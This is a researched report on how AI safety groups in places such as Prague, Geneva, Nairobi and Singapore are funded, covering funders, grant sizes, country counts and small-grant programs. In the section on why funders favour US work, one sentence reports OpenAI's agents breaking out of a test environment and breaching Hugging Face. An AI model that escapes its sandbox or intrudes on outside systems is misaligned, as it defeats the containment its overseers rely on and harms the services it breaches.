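# How AI safety organizations outside the Bay Area and London are funded

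## The organizations and the kinds of money they receive

AI safety organizations are nonprofits, university groups and a few small companies that work to reduce catastrophic AI risk, the risk that advanced AI causes very large-scale harm through misuse or because people lose control of it. Funders in the San Francisco Bay Area and London allocate most of the philanthropic money for this work, and many of the largest organizations are based in the same two places. A growing number of groups work elsewhere, in cities such as Prague, Geneva, Nairobi and Singapore. This report covers how those groups are funded. It deals mainly with groups outside the United States and the United Kingdom, because a group in Boston or Manchester may also be far from grantmakers but shares a currency and charity law with many of them.

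### What the organizations do

Technical researchers study how AI systems behave and how to control them. The Alignment of Complex Systems group (ACS) does this at Charles University in Prague, and Kulveit is one of its researchers. In a 2025 hiring notice, ACS sought people to study how language models conceive of themselves, how ideologies spread between AIs, and how humanity might gradually lose influence. It offered one- or two-year contracts at $80,000 to $300,000, in Prague, London or the Bay Area.

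Policy organizations work on laws and international agreements. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance in Geneva teaches diplomats and international civil servants about AI, studies what multilateral bodies could do to govern it, and drafts recommendations for them.

Training programs bring new people into the field. ILINA (2024), a program for talented Africans, runs a research fellowship and a 12-week seminar for undergraduates, held in person in Nairobi and online for the rest of the continent. Some of its alumni have gone on to fellowships abroad.

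Community building means giving people who already work on AI safety a place to meet. The Singapore AI Safety Hub (SASH) opened as a co-working, events and community space, and has since moved into training as well. Its call for fellows, *The Singapore AI Safety Fellowship applications open* (2026), offered them SGD 5,000 a month for three months in Singapore, plus housing, travel and up to $30,000 of computing per project. Many groups mix activities like this, so one organization may apply to several different kinds of funders.

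### Why they live on gifts and public money

Hardly any of this work has a paying customer. Diplomats do not expect to pay for briefings, and a training program for students in Nairobi could not charge enough to cover its costs. The main benefit, a lower chance of catastrophe, reaches everyone whether or not they pay for it, so markets tend to undersupply it. Research has the same difficulty. At the Singapore hub's launch party, a speaker from the research nonprofit FAR.AI described its niche as work too resource-intensive for academia and not yet ready for commercialisation.

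Advice is a partial exception. SaferAI is a French organization that specializes in risk management. Its founder, Campos (2025), told an audience in *The EU Code of Practice* that it advises governments and companies and co-wrote the safety framework of G42, an Emirati AI company. But SaferAI has also sought donations through a project page on Manifund, an online platform where donors fund public proposals. With another $300,000, its leaders planned to hire researchers and start paying the executive director, who had been drawing no salary and living on other grants.

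Governments are the other source of funding. Singapore's AI safety institute works through the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, which is supported by a national research grant of $50 million (presumably Singapore dollars), according to the institute. Few independent groups can get that much public money.

### Six kinds of income

**Core funding** is money an organization may spend on anything within its mission, including rent, accounting and the director's salary. Funders usually call it "general support". Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder (called Open Philanthropy until 2025), recommended $1,461,194 in general support to the Simon Institute over two years, according to Good Ventures, the foundation of Coefficient Giving's main donors. General support can still carry conditions. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a US-run process that helps wealthy donors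 choose grants, requires grantees by default to release their intellectual property openly.

**A project grant** pays for a stated piece of work with its own budget and end date. Open Philanthropy recommended $212,510 over two years to Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, a Spanish-speaking research group, for a website about AI risk scenarios. It also recommended $130,000 to the Swiss university ETH Zürich for a benchmark that measures whether AI agents can defeat defenses from the academic literature. Project budgets often limit overhead, meaning shared costs such as rent and administration, so a group funded only by project grants has to find other money for the rest of its rent. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit in San Francisco, capped overhead at 10% in its latest AI call, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest last updated in November 2026.

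**Small grants** overlap with project grants in size, but differ mainly in being faster and less formal. One or a few people approve them, often for an individual or an untested idea. BlueDot Impact, a training organization that began giving grants at scale in 2026, takes five days on average to decide on grants of up to $20,000.

**Research grants** come from public science agencies, which pay researchers at universities and institutes after outside experts review their proposals. These agencies fund every field of science, so safety researchers compete with physicists and historians. At one 2026 meeting, the Austrian Science Fund (FWF, 2026) approved 108 of 407 applications. Of those, 57 ordinary projects received a total of €26 million, an average of about €456,000 each. JUNIOR STAR, a Czech scheme for early-career scientists, gives up to CZK 25 million (roughly €1 million) over five years,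 according to GACR's *Belgian and Ukrainian agencies looking for foreign reviewers for panels*.

Under **a contract**, a government or company pays for a defined service, such as a risk assessment or a training course, and can refuse to pay if the supplier does not deliver. Public bodies usually choose the supplier through a tender, a formal process in which suppliers submit competing bids.

**Individual donations** come from members of the public, either directly or through a pooled fund whose staff choose the recipients. One such pool, the Emerging Challenges Fund, took in $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*. That is about $690 per donor. Longview is now closing the fund.

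The table gives rough ranges. For core funding, the sizes are those of recent grants to groups outside the hubs.

| Kind of income | Typical size | Duration | Decision time | Strings attached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core funding | $100,000 to $1.5 million | Often two or three years | About five months in a Survival and Flourishing Fund round; often unpublished elsewhere | Few limits on spending; sometimes open release of results |
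| Project grant | $30,000 to $1 million | One to two years | About three months, sometimes much longer | Stated work and budget; sometimes a cap on overhead |
| Small grant | A few hundred dollars to $200,000 | Up to about a year | Five days to eight weeks | The purpose in the application |
| Research grant | About €450,000 to €1 million | Several years | Several months | Peer review; usually a host university or institute |
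| Contract | The buyer sets it | The buyer sets it | The timetable of the tender | Defined deliverables and deadlines |
| Individual donation | Hundreds of dollars | One-off or monthly | Immediate | Usually none |

Published decision times are best treated as minimums. Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, closed two calls for AI safety research in May 2026 and promised decisions by summer. Manifund found that it had announced no awards from either call by November 1. The Survival and Flourishing Fund kept closer to its schedule for core funding, but applicants who met the April 22 deadline learned the result on September 30 and were due to be paid before the end of the year. Small organizations need other money to cover payroll while they wait.

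### From donor to salary

In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended that Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian entrepreneur, give the ILINA program in Nairobi $121,000 outright, plus up to $459,000 to match other donors' contributions. Nearly four-fifths of the potential $580,000 therefore depends on ILINA finding other donors.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund takes open applications, but several large funders mostly find grantees themselves. According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving usually finds grantees through its own research, though it runs some open calls, the Swiss nonprofit Macroscopic leaves most proposals unanswered, and the Astralis Foundation accepts no unsolicited requests. This probably favors people whom grantmakers already meet at offices and conferences. BASE, a group seeking money on Manifund for a fellowship for Black researchers, thought Coefficient Giving was unlikely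 to pick its candidates soon because of geographic distance. BASE was fundraising when it wrote this, so its claim is somewhat weaker evidence.

Eligibility by country varies among funders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund can recommend grants to nonprofits in most countries, but not in those the United States has declared foreign adversaries. It ordinarily considers companies only in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. The data company Mercor limits its new safety fund to applicants in the United States and the United Kingdom, while the GTR AI Safety Fund in Berlin has no geographic focus.

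After Tallinn agrees to a grant, a charity pays it, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund is a website and an evaluation process and pays no grants itself. It has a donor-advised fund (an account that a US charity legally owns and makes grants from on the donor's advice) at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Payment normally takes about 20 business days, but the charity's checks can add one to three months. The paying charity also decides what the grantee must report.

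The formal recipient of ILINA's funding is the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a US charity that acts as its fiscal sponsor, meaning that it receives and administers money for a project without a suitable legal entity of its own. Tallinn had also given BERI more than $7 million by July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* entry. The Prague group ACS received its 2026 grant through a charity named Epistea US. In the same round, the Simon Institute, the Singapore hub and the French Center for AI Safety received their grants directly, without an American intermediary.

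The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* names the foundation as the funder of a research fellowship in Cape Town and AI Safety South Africa as the organization driving it. Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship* gives an unusually detailed budget, with a cost of about $20,500 per fellow. Of each dollar, 46 cents go to the fellow's stipend, 10 to accommodation, 9 to research managers' salaries and 8 to the fiscal sponsor. The rest covers items such as travel, meals, computing and a reserve.

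How much a grant buys depends heavily on location. ILINA asked donors for enough to pay each junior fellow $12,000, and its appeal still had $79,950 to raise, according to Manifund's *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*. The 2026 program offers $5,000 for several months of part-time work, according to the listing *Junior Research Fellowship*. The lowest salary in the ACS notice would cover sixteen of these $5,000 scholarships. This comparison overstates the difference in prices, since ACS was hiring full-time researchers and ILINA supports beginners, but it shows why a grant that would be small in California can fund a whole cohort in Nairobi.

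### Three meanings of "foreign money"

People may call a grant foreign because the donor lives abroad, because the fund is legally based abroad, or because the donor made the fortune abroad. These criteria can point to different countries, as they do for Jaan Tallinn's giving. The account that pays his grants is in California. Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list* (2026) presents him as an Estonian, and readers who make the usual assumption that he lives in Estonia would count a grant to a group in Prague or Paris as money from a fellow European.

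Tallinn's wealth is hard to tie to one place. He earned it as a founding engineer of the internet telephone service Skype and then as a start-up investor, and by 2020 he kept most of it in cryptocurrency (Kahn, 2020, *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*). This affected his giving commitment for 2024, which he set at 20,000 times the year's lowest price of ether, a cryptocurrency, or $42 million. He funded $51 million in grants that year, according to *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2025).

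Excluding a matching pledge, the 2026 award to ACS in Prague consists of $730,000 from Tallinn and $622,000 from Dustin Moskovitz, the American co-founder of Facebook. This money is 54% European if classified by donor, but entirely American if classified by the charity that first receives it. Pooled funds are even harder to classify. Astralis, for example, is a British nonprofit with a Swedish sister foundation that combines money from more than a dozen donors in several countries and passes some of it to groups in Singapore and Geneva.

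## How large US and UK funders give, and how much reaches other countries

Coefficient Giving gave more to AI safety in 2025 than all the other large US and UK funders combined. A group in Prague or Nairobi that wants a large grant therefore depends heavily on how Coefficient Giving's staff look for people to fund, although several other funders are now growing fast.

### Who holds the money

The table uses the November 2026 estimates by Manifund, some of which are best guesses from public information.

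| Funder | AI safety giving in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Main way of finding grantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Own research, plus some open calls |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Own research, then advice to donors |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Open applications and panels of evaluators |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Calls aimed at academics |
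| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | Own choice, with no application route for AI safety |

The first figure combines two of Coefficient's public grant lists: $324.3 million from a fund for AI and $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks in general, so it probably includes some money for other causes. In Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking reports a lower total of $351 million, which covers technical safety, security and fieldbuilding but apparently not AI policy. The comparable figure for 2024 was $168 million. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025.

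Coefficient's public lists also lag behind its decisions. Manifund found no entry for the $160 million that Coefficient committed to Resolution, a new alignment research organization under Geoffrey Irving, or for a grant of more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, a technical lab in Berkeley. Totals for 2026 are even harder to reconcile. TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) reports that Coefficient is on track to give away $2 billion in 2026 across all its causes, about half of it to global health charities. That half, plus over $1 billion for AI and more than $150 million for biosecurity, exceeds $2 billion, so the two sources are probably counting different things, such as payments and multi-year commitments.

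Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, but its staff also directed over $200 million from other donors in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. Moskovitz has also become a second funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). In its 2026 main round, SFF recommended $63.13 million across 115 grants, more than double the high end of its estimate, and Moskovitz is providing $29.03 million of that. An organization with grants from both Coefficient and SFF may therefore have fewer independent donors than it appears to.

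Longview mainly advises wealthy donors, and most of the money it directs goes to grantees from those donors rather than from Longview's own funds. It directed over $75 million across all causes in 2025. Its hiring materials gave a target of $200 million for 2026, but Longview has since removed that page and now says only that the year will be "substantially bigger".

Schmidt Sciences gave its $10 million to 27 academic projects and later added a second group of 21. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI and plans to spend at least $1 billion this year, as TNW reports, but much of that is for curing diseases and for other programs. In June it was finalizing more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which includes model safety and biosecurity. By November 1 it had not named the recipients, so outsiders can't yet tell how much will leave the United States.

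### How they find the people they fund

Coefficient's approach has changed little since 2024, when, under its old name, Open Philanthropy, it expected to find most opportunities through "proactive searching and networking" and to fund very few unsolicited proposals. Its staff now also look for founders of organizations that do not yet exist. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, the head of its AI governance team says that grantmakers work out what organization should exist, headhunt a suitable person to run it, and persuade that person to take the money. A headhunter starts with people whom colleagues can vouch for. Coefficient is especially interested in staff at frontier AI companies, most of whom live in the Bay Area or London.

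Faster decisions may strengthen this tendency. A typical Coefficient Giving grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute that Fields Medal-winning mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. A Fields Medal is easier to check from a distance than a good reputation among students and officials in Nairobi, and a grantmaker who needs months to check that reputation may well spend them on something else.

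Open calls reach further, since people far from the hubs can find and answer them without an introduction. Coefficient Giving takes rolling applications for training programs, events, local groups and co-working spaces, and aims to decide within three months. Its call for AI governance projects, which closed in January 2026, was open to individuals and organizations worldwide, according to a listing of its *Request for Proposals*. Applicants who already know a grantmaker still have an advantage, because they can ask what size of budget is realistic and which parts of a plan will look weak.

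Longview has no open call at present and finds grantees through its own research. Its Frontier AI Fund supported 18 organizations in its first nine months, so groups its staff don't know about have little chance of funding. The OpenAI Foundation is recruiting for 15 roles, all in San Francisco, so its future grantmakers will be in the same city as many of the people seeking its funding. Schmidt Sciences relies on public calls and accepts no unsolicited proposals, and its focus on academic research excludes many training and policy groups.

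The Survival and Flourishing Fund instead uses panels of evaluators called recommenders. Applicants normally enter a round by winning a smaller, faster Speculation Grant. The recommenders read the applications and give each one a marginal utility function, a curve showing how much good an extra dollar would do as the total grant grows. A recommender might value a group's first $100,000 highly, because it pays the director, and the next $100,000 much less. The funder draws similar curves for how much he wants to defer to each recommender. Software then simulates many ways of dividing the money, and the funder makes final adjustments.

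Twelve recommenders took part in 2025. The nine who agreed to be named include Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an academic in Cambridge, England. Judging by their public roles, none of the nine works mainly in Africa, Asia or Latin America. In 2026 the fund's organizers also asked a panel of outside organizations for opinions on 30 to 35 disputed grants. Manifund lists nine members, four of them named, and all four are American. The panel could not approve or veto grants, but its members were more likely to know an applicant in Berkeley than one in Singapore.

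Lightcone Commons, a newer platform run by the Berkeley nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, copies much of this process. It expected to grant about $45 million in its first round. Its evaluators may recommend any organization in the world, even one that never applied. That is more open than a call with a deadline, but the organizers draw evaluators from their own and the funders' networks, and evaluators can only recommend groups they have heard of.

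### Rules that exclude applicants by country

Few large philanthropic funders exclude whole countries outright. The clearest exception among recent funds is Mercor's $5 million program, which funds only researchers based in the United States or the United Kingdom and pays the money to their institutions.

AI Forge, a joint program of the US defense research agency DARPA and the US National Science Foundation, has a narrower rule. Its current call is open only to US universities. Awards are about $1.5 million over one year for work on subjects such as interpretability and the control of AI systems. Nvidia has similarly restricted computing "valued at $250 million" over five years to UK research on the safety and security of AI agents.

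Other rules only favor certain places. The Foresight Institute's latest call, which closed on October 31, accepted applications from other countries but strongly preferred people who would work in person at its San Francisco or Berlin sites.

These limits explain little of the overall pattern. Mercor's whole program is about 1% of what Coefficient gave in 2025, and Coefficient can fund recipients in many countries. Most of the difference must come from which eligible groups funders choose, or from who applies.

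### A count of one funder's grants

*SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists the recipient, the amount and the charity that receives the money for each of the 88 entries in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, which allows a rough count by country. The entries add up to the announced $34.33 million.

The count below lists each grant under the country where the group mainly works. Where that is unclear, the country is inferred from the receiving charity's legal form, such as "z.s." for a Czech association, "e.V." for a German one or "Stichting" for a Dutch foundation. A grant to an American charity counts as American unless the group clearly works elsewhere, as ILINA does in Kenya. Amounts include matching pledges.

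| Country | Grants | Amount | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech Republic | 4 | $949,000 | ACS, Live Theory, FABRIC, Amplifying AI Safety |
| Switzerland | 1 | $400,000 | Simon Institute |
| Kenya | 1 | $369,000 | ILINA |
| Singapore | 1 | $336,000 | Singapore AI Safety Hub |
| France | 1 | $311,000 | SaferAI |
| Germany | 1 | $251,000 | OAISIS, a project for AI whistleblowers |
| Netherlands | 1 | $101,000 | Legal Safety Lab |
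| Canada | 1 | $101,000 | A University of Toronto research group |
| Israel | 1 | $82,000 | ALTER, a policy and research group |
| **All nine countries** | **12** | **$2.90 million** | |
| United Kingdom | At least 8 | $2.79 million | Including GovAI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience |
| United States or unclear | 68 | $28.64 million | |

Groups identifiably outside the United States and the United Kingdom received 14% of the grants but only 8.4% of the money. Their average grant was about $242,000, against $421,000 in the last row. Continental Europe received more than two-thirds of that $2.90 million. Kenya was the only African country represented, and no recipient was identifiably Latin American.

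The true share is probably higher than 8.4%, mainly because US charities receive money for people who work elsewhere. Ten of the groups in the last row received their grants entirely through Ashgro or Players Philanthropy Fund, two American fiscal sponsors. One of the ten, AI Safety Camp, runs mostly online. Counting all ten as foreign would raise the share to 13.7%. That surely includes too many groups, but the method also misses American organizations that do substantial work abroad, such as The Future Society, which does much of its policy work in Europe.

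One large grant can affect the foreign share as much as all ten of these groups together. SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA, has a Swiss foundation, but its $1.5 million grant went to the American charity SecureBio. Counting that grant as Swiss would raise the foreign share to 12.8%, even though SecureDNA works on biosecurity, not AI safety. Also counting all ten sponsored groups as foreign would raise it to 18%.

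Other errors overstate the foreign share. ACS recruits for London and the Bay Area as well as Prague, so part of its "Czech" money may pay salaries in the hubs. Live Theory and Amplifying AI Safety count as Czech only because the Czech charity Epistea received their grants. Without those two, the foreign share falls to 8%.

The biggest American grants also lower the percentage. Eight grants of more than $1 million made up a third of the round, led by $2.04 million for the AI Futures Project, which writes forecasts of AI development. Without those eight, the share of the twelve foreign groups rises to 12.6%. The effect would be far larger at Coefficient, where the grant to Resolution alone is 55 times the combined total for the nine countries. The 8.4% share is therefore not a sound basis for estimating how much of Coefficient's $409 million went abroad. A count there would depend mostly on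 where a handful of very large grantees employ their staff, and on grants missing from the public lists.

Early figures from 2026 suggest that existing grantees abroad are benefiting unequally from the larger round. ACS's award before matching rose from $400,000 in 2025 to $1.35 million in 2026. ILINA's maximum award also rose, from $369,000 to $580,000, but most of the 2026 award depends on other donors, while none of the 2025 award did.

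Academic calls may spread money more widely. ELLIS, a European machine-learning network, says six of the 28 people in the 2026 class of AI2050, a Schmidt Sciences fellowship, are its researchers. This is weak evidence about AI safety, because AI2050 covers beneficial AI much more broadly and ELLIS has members in the United Kingdom. But distant reviewers can judge applicants from established universities by their publications and references, which a new policy group in Nairobi or Bogotá usually lacks.

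### Why so little reaches other countries

Legal cost is the easiest explanation to check, and it seems a minor one for grants of this size. Coefficient Giving passes its recommendations to partners such as the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which carry out the legal checks and enable it to support foreign charities and universities. Of the twelve grants in the table, only ILINA's clearly went to an American charity. However, the Survival and Flourishing Fund warns that Tallinn may not complete a grant if the logistics are too difficult or slow. Legal work also takes a larger share of an $80,000 grant than of an $800,000 one, so it may prevent some small grants, which the table would not show.

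In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, Coefficient's head of AI governance puts policy work in "many important but currently neglected countries" first on a list of gaps, and says such gaps exist mainly because funders don't receive promising proposals. This is plausible, because many countries have only a few people working on catastrophic AI risk, and funders can only support organizations that someone has started.

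But "promising" is the funder's own judgment, and people who expect to be rejected may not apply. Success rates by country would help explain the gap. If applicants in Nairobi and Berkeley with similar experience succeeded equally often, a shortage of applicants would explain most of it. If those in Nairobi failed more often, funders' networks or priorities would be the likelier cause. The Survival and Flourishing Fund names the groups it recommends but not the ones it rejects, so outsiders cannot calculate these rates.

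The fund's 2025 figures allow a small test of the network explanation. The fund divided its recommenders into three panels and also created an artificial recommender by averaging all their curves. A group gets money from the average when many recommenders rate it fairly highly, but it can still do well without such broad support if a few rate it very highly.

Only two of the twelve foreign groups, ILINA and the Singapore hub, received anything from the average, compared with 29 of the other 76 entries. ACS is the extreme case, with $689,000 from one panel of three recommenders, $17,000 from the main panel of six, and nothing from the average. This pattern would arise if most recommenders knew little about groups abroad and one or two enthusiasts decided whether a group got money, but also if recommenders knew the groups well and disagreed about their work. With only twelve foreign groups,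 the gap could easily be chance. I would not put much weight on it alone, but it fits with how funders describe their searches.

Matching pledges may also favor well-connected groups. Applicants who agreed to take some of their money as matching pledges received a boost in the 2025 calculation, but they had to find other donors to collect that money. The foreign groups took about 23% of their money as matching pledges, compared with 28% for the whole round. They were therefore slightly less exposed to the risk of not finding a match, but may also have been slightly less able to use the boost.

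Some funders may also believe that work in the United States matters most. The leading AI companies are there, and some jobs have to be done nearby. After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and breached the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Redwood's chief scientist and two researchers from the evaluator METR spent six days investigating on OpenAI's premises, according to TNW. A team in Nairobi would have struggled to do that at short notice. The same applies to policy work aimed at Washington, where Coefficient recently hired a new head of AI policy.

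It applies much less to theoretical research, benchmarks or training, which people can do almost anywhere. Not all funders share the underlying judgment, either. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offers about $10 million on the premise that AI will be safer if a wider range of democratic countries shape it. Coefficient's own list of gaps suggests that its staff also want more work in other countries, at least on policy.

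Grantmakers' time probably explains a good part of what remains. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its impact, and most of its catastrophic-risk grants of over $20 million date from 2026. Committing $1 billion in grants the size of the average foreign one in the table would take more than 4,000 decisions. A few dozen large grants can commit the same amount, but only to organizations that can already spend tens of millions, and most of those are in the hubs. Headhunting founders in neglected countries takes much more staff time than assessing applications and renewals. Coefficient is hiring more grantmakers, and in September it opened Project Tailwind, a call for founders of new AI safety organizations. Its grants start at $200,000, not far below the average for the twelve foreign groups.

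## Small grants and regranting

Project Tailwind's $200,000 minimum is far above what a new group needs to run a first course or rent a room for a few months. Other programs make smaller grants, often through regranting, in which a donor gives a budget to another person or fund that chooses the recipients. Manifund traces the model to the FTX Future Fund, the charitable fund of a failed cryptocurrency exchange, and has run its own AI safety regranting program every year since 2023.

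### From application to final report

BlueDot's *Rapid Grants* sets out one of the shortest grant procedures. The applicant spends about 15 minutes describing a plan and a budget. BlueDot's staff look for a worthwhile direction, evidence that the person can make progress and a clear use for the money. If they approve the grant, the applicant submits a claim online, and BlueDot pays a lump sum after any checks, sometimes minus transfer and exchange costs. The grantee needs written approval for major changes and sends a short report within 60 days of finishing the work.

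Larger grants come with closer supervision. BlueDot's *Career Transition Grants* pay people to move full-time into AI safety or biosecurity. Staff may contact a reference and interview the applicant. Grantees send weekly updates and return any unspent money if they find a job.

Most of Manifund's grantmaking happens in public. The applicant posts a proposal with a minimum budget, and regrantors and ordinary donors ask questions underneath it and offer money. One regrantor can fund a project alone. Manifund's staff then approve the project, and the grantee signs a digital agreement and starts the payout online. *Money, taste, dealflow, hustle, trust* (2026), by Manifund's founder, Austin Chen, describes this online system. The grantee posts progress updates and the final report on the same page as the proposal.

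Thirteen regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*. Individual grants can be small. *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*, by Joel Becker, lists eight grants ranging from $1,500 to $17,550 and totaling $51,000.

The other common arrangement is a small panel of reviewers. In July 2026, three reviewers chose the winners of a $1 million round on the new platform grantmaking.ai, which one donor financed. Winners promised quarterly public updates. The organizers also set aside $100,000 in regranting budgets for the people who wrote the best comments on applications, according to *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*.

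### Why new groups start here

A new group often has no legal entity, and these programs rarely require one. Manifund's *grantmaking.ai* invites individuals to apply, and BlueDot pays them too. A founder can therefore test an idea first and register a charity only if the idea works.

Large funders are already short of staff time and have little reason to compete for these applicants. *We're building grantmaking.ai* argues that big institutions struggle to assess grants of $5,000 to $50,000 cost-effectively. But EA Funds, a group of pooled charitable funds, points out that a first $25,000 often determines whether an applicant's pilot happens.

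Regrantors can also act on personal knowledge that would not persuade a committee. Manifund argues that every grantmaker's view is limited by location, network and expertise, so many part-time regrantors will find projects that a central staff would miss. This could greatly help groups outside the hubs, but only if some regrantors know people in those places.

Payment rules exclude some applicants. BlueDot cannot send money to 23 countries and territories, including India, China, Venezuela and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. India and China together have more than a third of the world's people.

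### How the programs compare

The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) in the table uses money from several donors to fill urgent gaps. JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at BlackRock, founded it in 2023. The BlueDot totals are from late November 2026, and most of the other figures are from Manifund's November 1 digest.

| Program | Usual grant | Decision time | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
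| BlueDot Rapid Grants | Up to $20,000 | About 5 days | About 1,360 grants, $4.3 million |
| BlueDot Seed Grants | $20,000 to $200,000 | About 4 weeks | 19 grants, $1.5 million |
| Manifund | Up to $500,000 | Sometimes days | About 167 projects and $7 million in ten months |
| grantmaking.ai | $5,000 to $50,000 | About two weeks after the priority deadline | 33 grants, $1 million |
| AISTOF | About $100,000 on Manifund | No stated time | More than 150 grants since September 2023 |
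| Speculation Grants | No stated range | Faster than the main round | Budgets of about $20 million |
| Lightcone Commons | No fixed range | About two months in the first round | About $45 million expected in the first round |
| Foresight nodes | $30,000 to $100,000 | About three months | One call, closed October 31 |

By November 1, BlueDot had made 1,276 grants totaling $9.15 million. Of these, 1,181 were rapid grants averaging about $3,000. The other 95 were career transition grants, which averaged $59,000 and accounted for more than 60% of the money. The early rapid grants were smaller. BlueDot's *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants* describes the first 77, most of which provided a few hundred dollars for computing and model access. BlueDot now makes about six rapid grants a day. BlueDot's *Grants* also lists newer grants for starting organizations and for journalists.

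AISTOF has about one full-time employee and no application form. *Find funding fast* recommends it for speed, but a group that Zhang has never heard of has few options besides posting a proposal on Manifund and hoping he reads it. This has some chance of working, since AISTOF made 28 grants on Manifund in the first ten months of 2026.

About 40 people make the Survival and Flourishing Fund's fast grants, called Speculation Grants, and each has $400,000 to $500,000 to give. Their combined budget was $4 million when the program started. Applicants usually need a Speculation Grant to have their applications evaluated in the fund's rounds, though recommenders can also admit applicants without one. The fund says that more than 95% of the applications it evaluated in past rounds had received a Speculation Grant, but this reflects the entry requirement and is not an acceptance rate.

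Lightcone Commons has a similar mechanism for projects that can't wait for the next funding round. Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* explains that an invited "direct grantor" can give a project, say, $10,000 immediately. If the project wins money in the next round, the first $10,000 refills the grantor's budget, so the grantor loses money only on projects that the round doesn't fund. Individuals, companies and groups outside the United States are all eligible, and funders pay the 5% fee on top of the grant. The platform had not published its first-round results by November 1, but one grantee, the prediction-market company Manifold Markets, reported an award of $275,000.

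Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offers cash, office space and computing, which could suit a researcher in Berlin. Foresight considers funding-only applications just in exceptional cases. It has added a community node in Cape Town, but this call offers no workspace there. The call also favored projects that use AI as their main tool, so a policy group or training program would have been a poor fit even in Berlin.

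Few acceptance rates are available, and those are low. grantmaking.ai funded 33 of 581 applications, or 5.7%. Its reviewers endorsed 91, so at least 58 endorsed projects went unfunded. The Corrigibility Research Fund, another Lightcone program, funded eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round.

Applicants had much better odds in late 2021. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues reported in *December 2021* that the Long-Term Future Fund had accepted 54% of applications in that period, not counting those it rejected at first sight. The comparable rate for grantmaking.ai is only 7.5%, even after excluding the 143 applications it screened out. Publicity and easy forms probably explain some of this difference, because they attract people who would not have written a longer application.

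### The end of the Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was for years the obvious place to apply for a first grant. It began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). EA Funds, which ran it, says it made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million. The fund gave $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024, usually in 100 to 200 grants, but in 2025 it made only 20, worth $1.2 million. On August 11, 2026, its managers announced that they were closing it.

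Caleb Parikh, the former lead manager of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), explains the decision to close it in the fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. He writes that few others funded AI safety in 2017, whereas several funders now run high-volume programs for technical research, career changes and policy. He also doubts that the field's greatest need is more hours of evaluation. He thinks full-time grantmakers seldom develop the deep knowledge needed to back an unfashionable idea, so LTFF relied on people who spent most of their time on other work. Those people had come to think that their other projects mattered more.

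Parikh's remaining reason was that grants to individuals, to companies and to work close to policy took a disproportionate amount of time and created legal and reputational risk for CEA. He ended up considering only what CEA could easily handle. He considers this a reasonable choice for CEA, but he doesn't want to work under it.

These reasons explain the managers' departure better than they explain the decline in 2025. Manifund and AISTOF were already active that year, but BlueDot, now the largest source of very small grants, gave less than $10,000. People seeking a first grant in 2025 had fewer funders to apply to than before or since.

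LTFF's managers are giving about $2.8 million of its remaining $3.7 million or so to existing applicants and similar projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons, and about $0.9 million to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. Oliver Habryka was an LTFF manager and also runs Lightcone Commons, so Lightcone waived its fees on this money. One reader replied that a bigger problem than fees was that, in such a small field, many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them.

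The successor has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, who previously led AI grantmaking at Astralis. It accepts applications at any time, doesn't require an introduction, and typically gives $10,000 to $150,000. The managers dropped the old name because they thought the old fund's record belonged to particular people, and they wanted donors to judge the new team on its own results. By November 1, no grant from the new fund had appeared in EA Funds' public database, and the fund warned on its application form that replies would take longer than the stated six to eight weeks.

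Money is the harder problem because the seed grant is less than a fifth of what LTFF used to give in a year, and the new fund has to raise the rest. Giving What We Can, which advises individual donors, writes in *Effective Altruism Funds* that it relied on LTFF for its recommendations but has not yet evaluated the successor.

### An office in Belgrade and a fellowship in Manila

In late 2023, AI Safety Hub Serbia opened an office in Belgrade with three months of funding from one donor. Rent and utilities cost about €550 a month, and the founder, Dušan Nešić, ran the office as a volunteer. Its main selling point was Serbia's visa policy, which lets Russian and Chinese researchers work close to the European Union.

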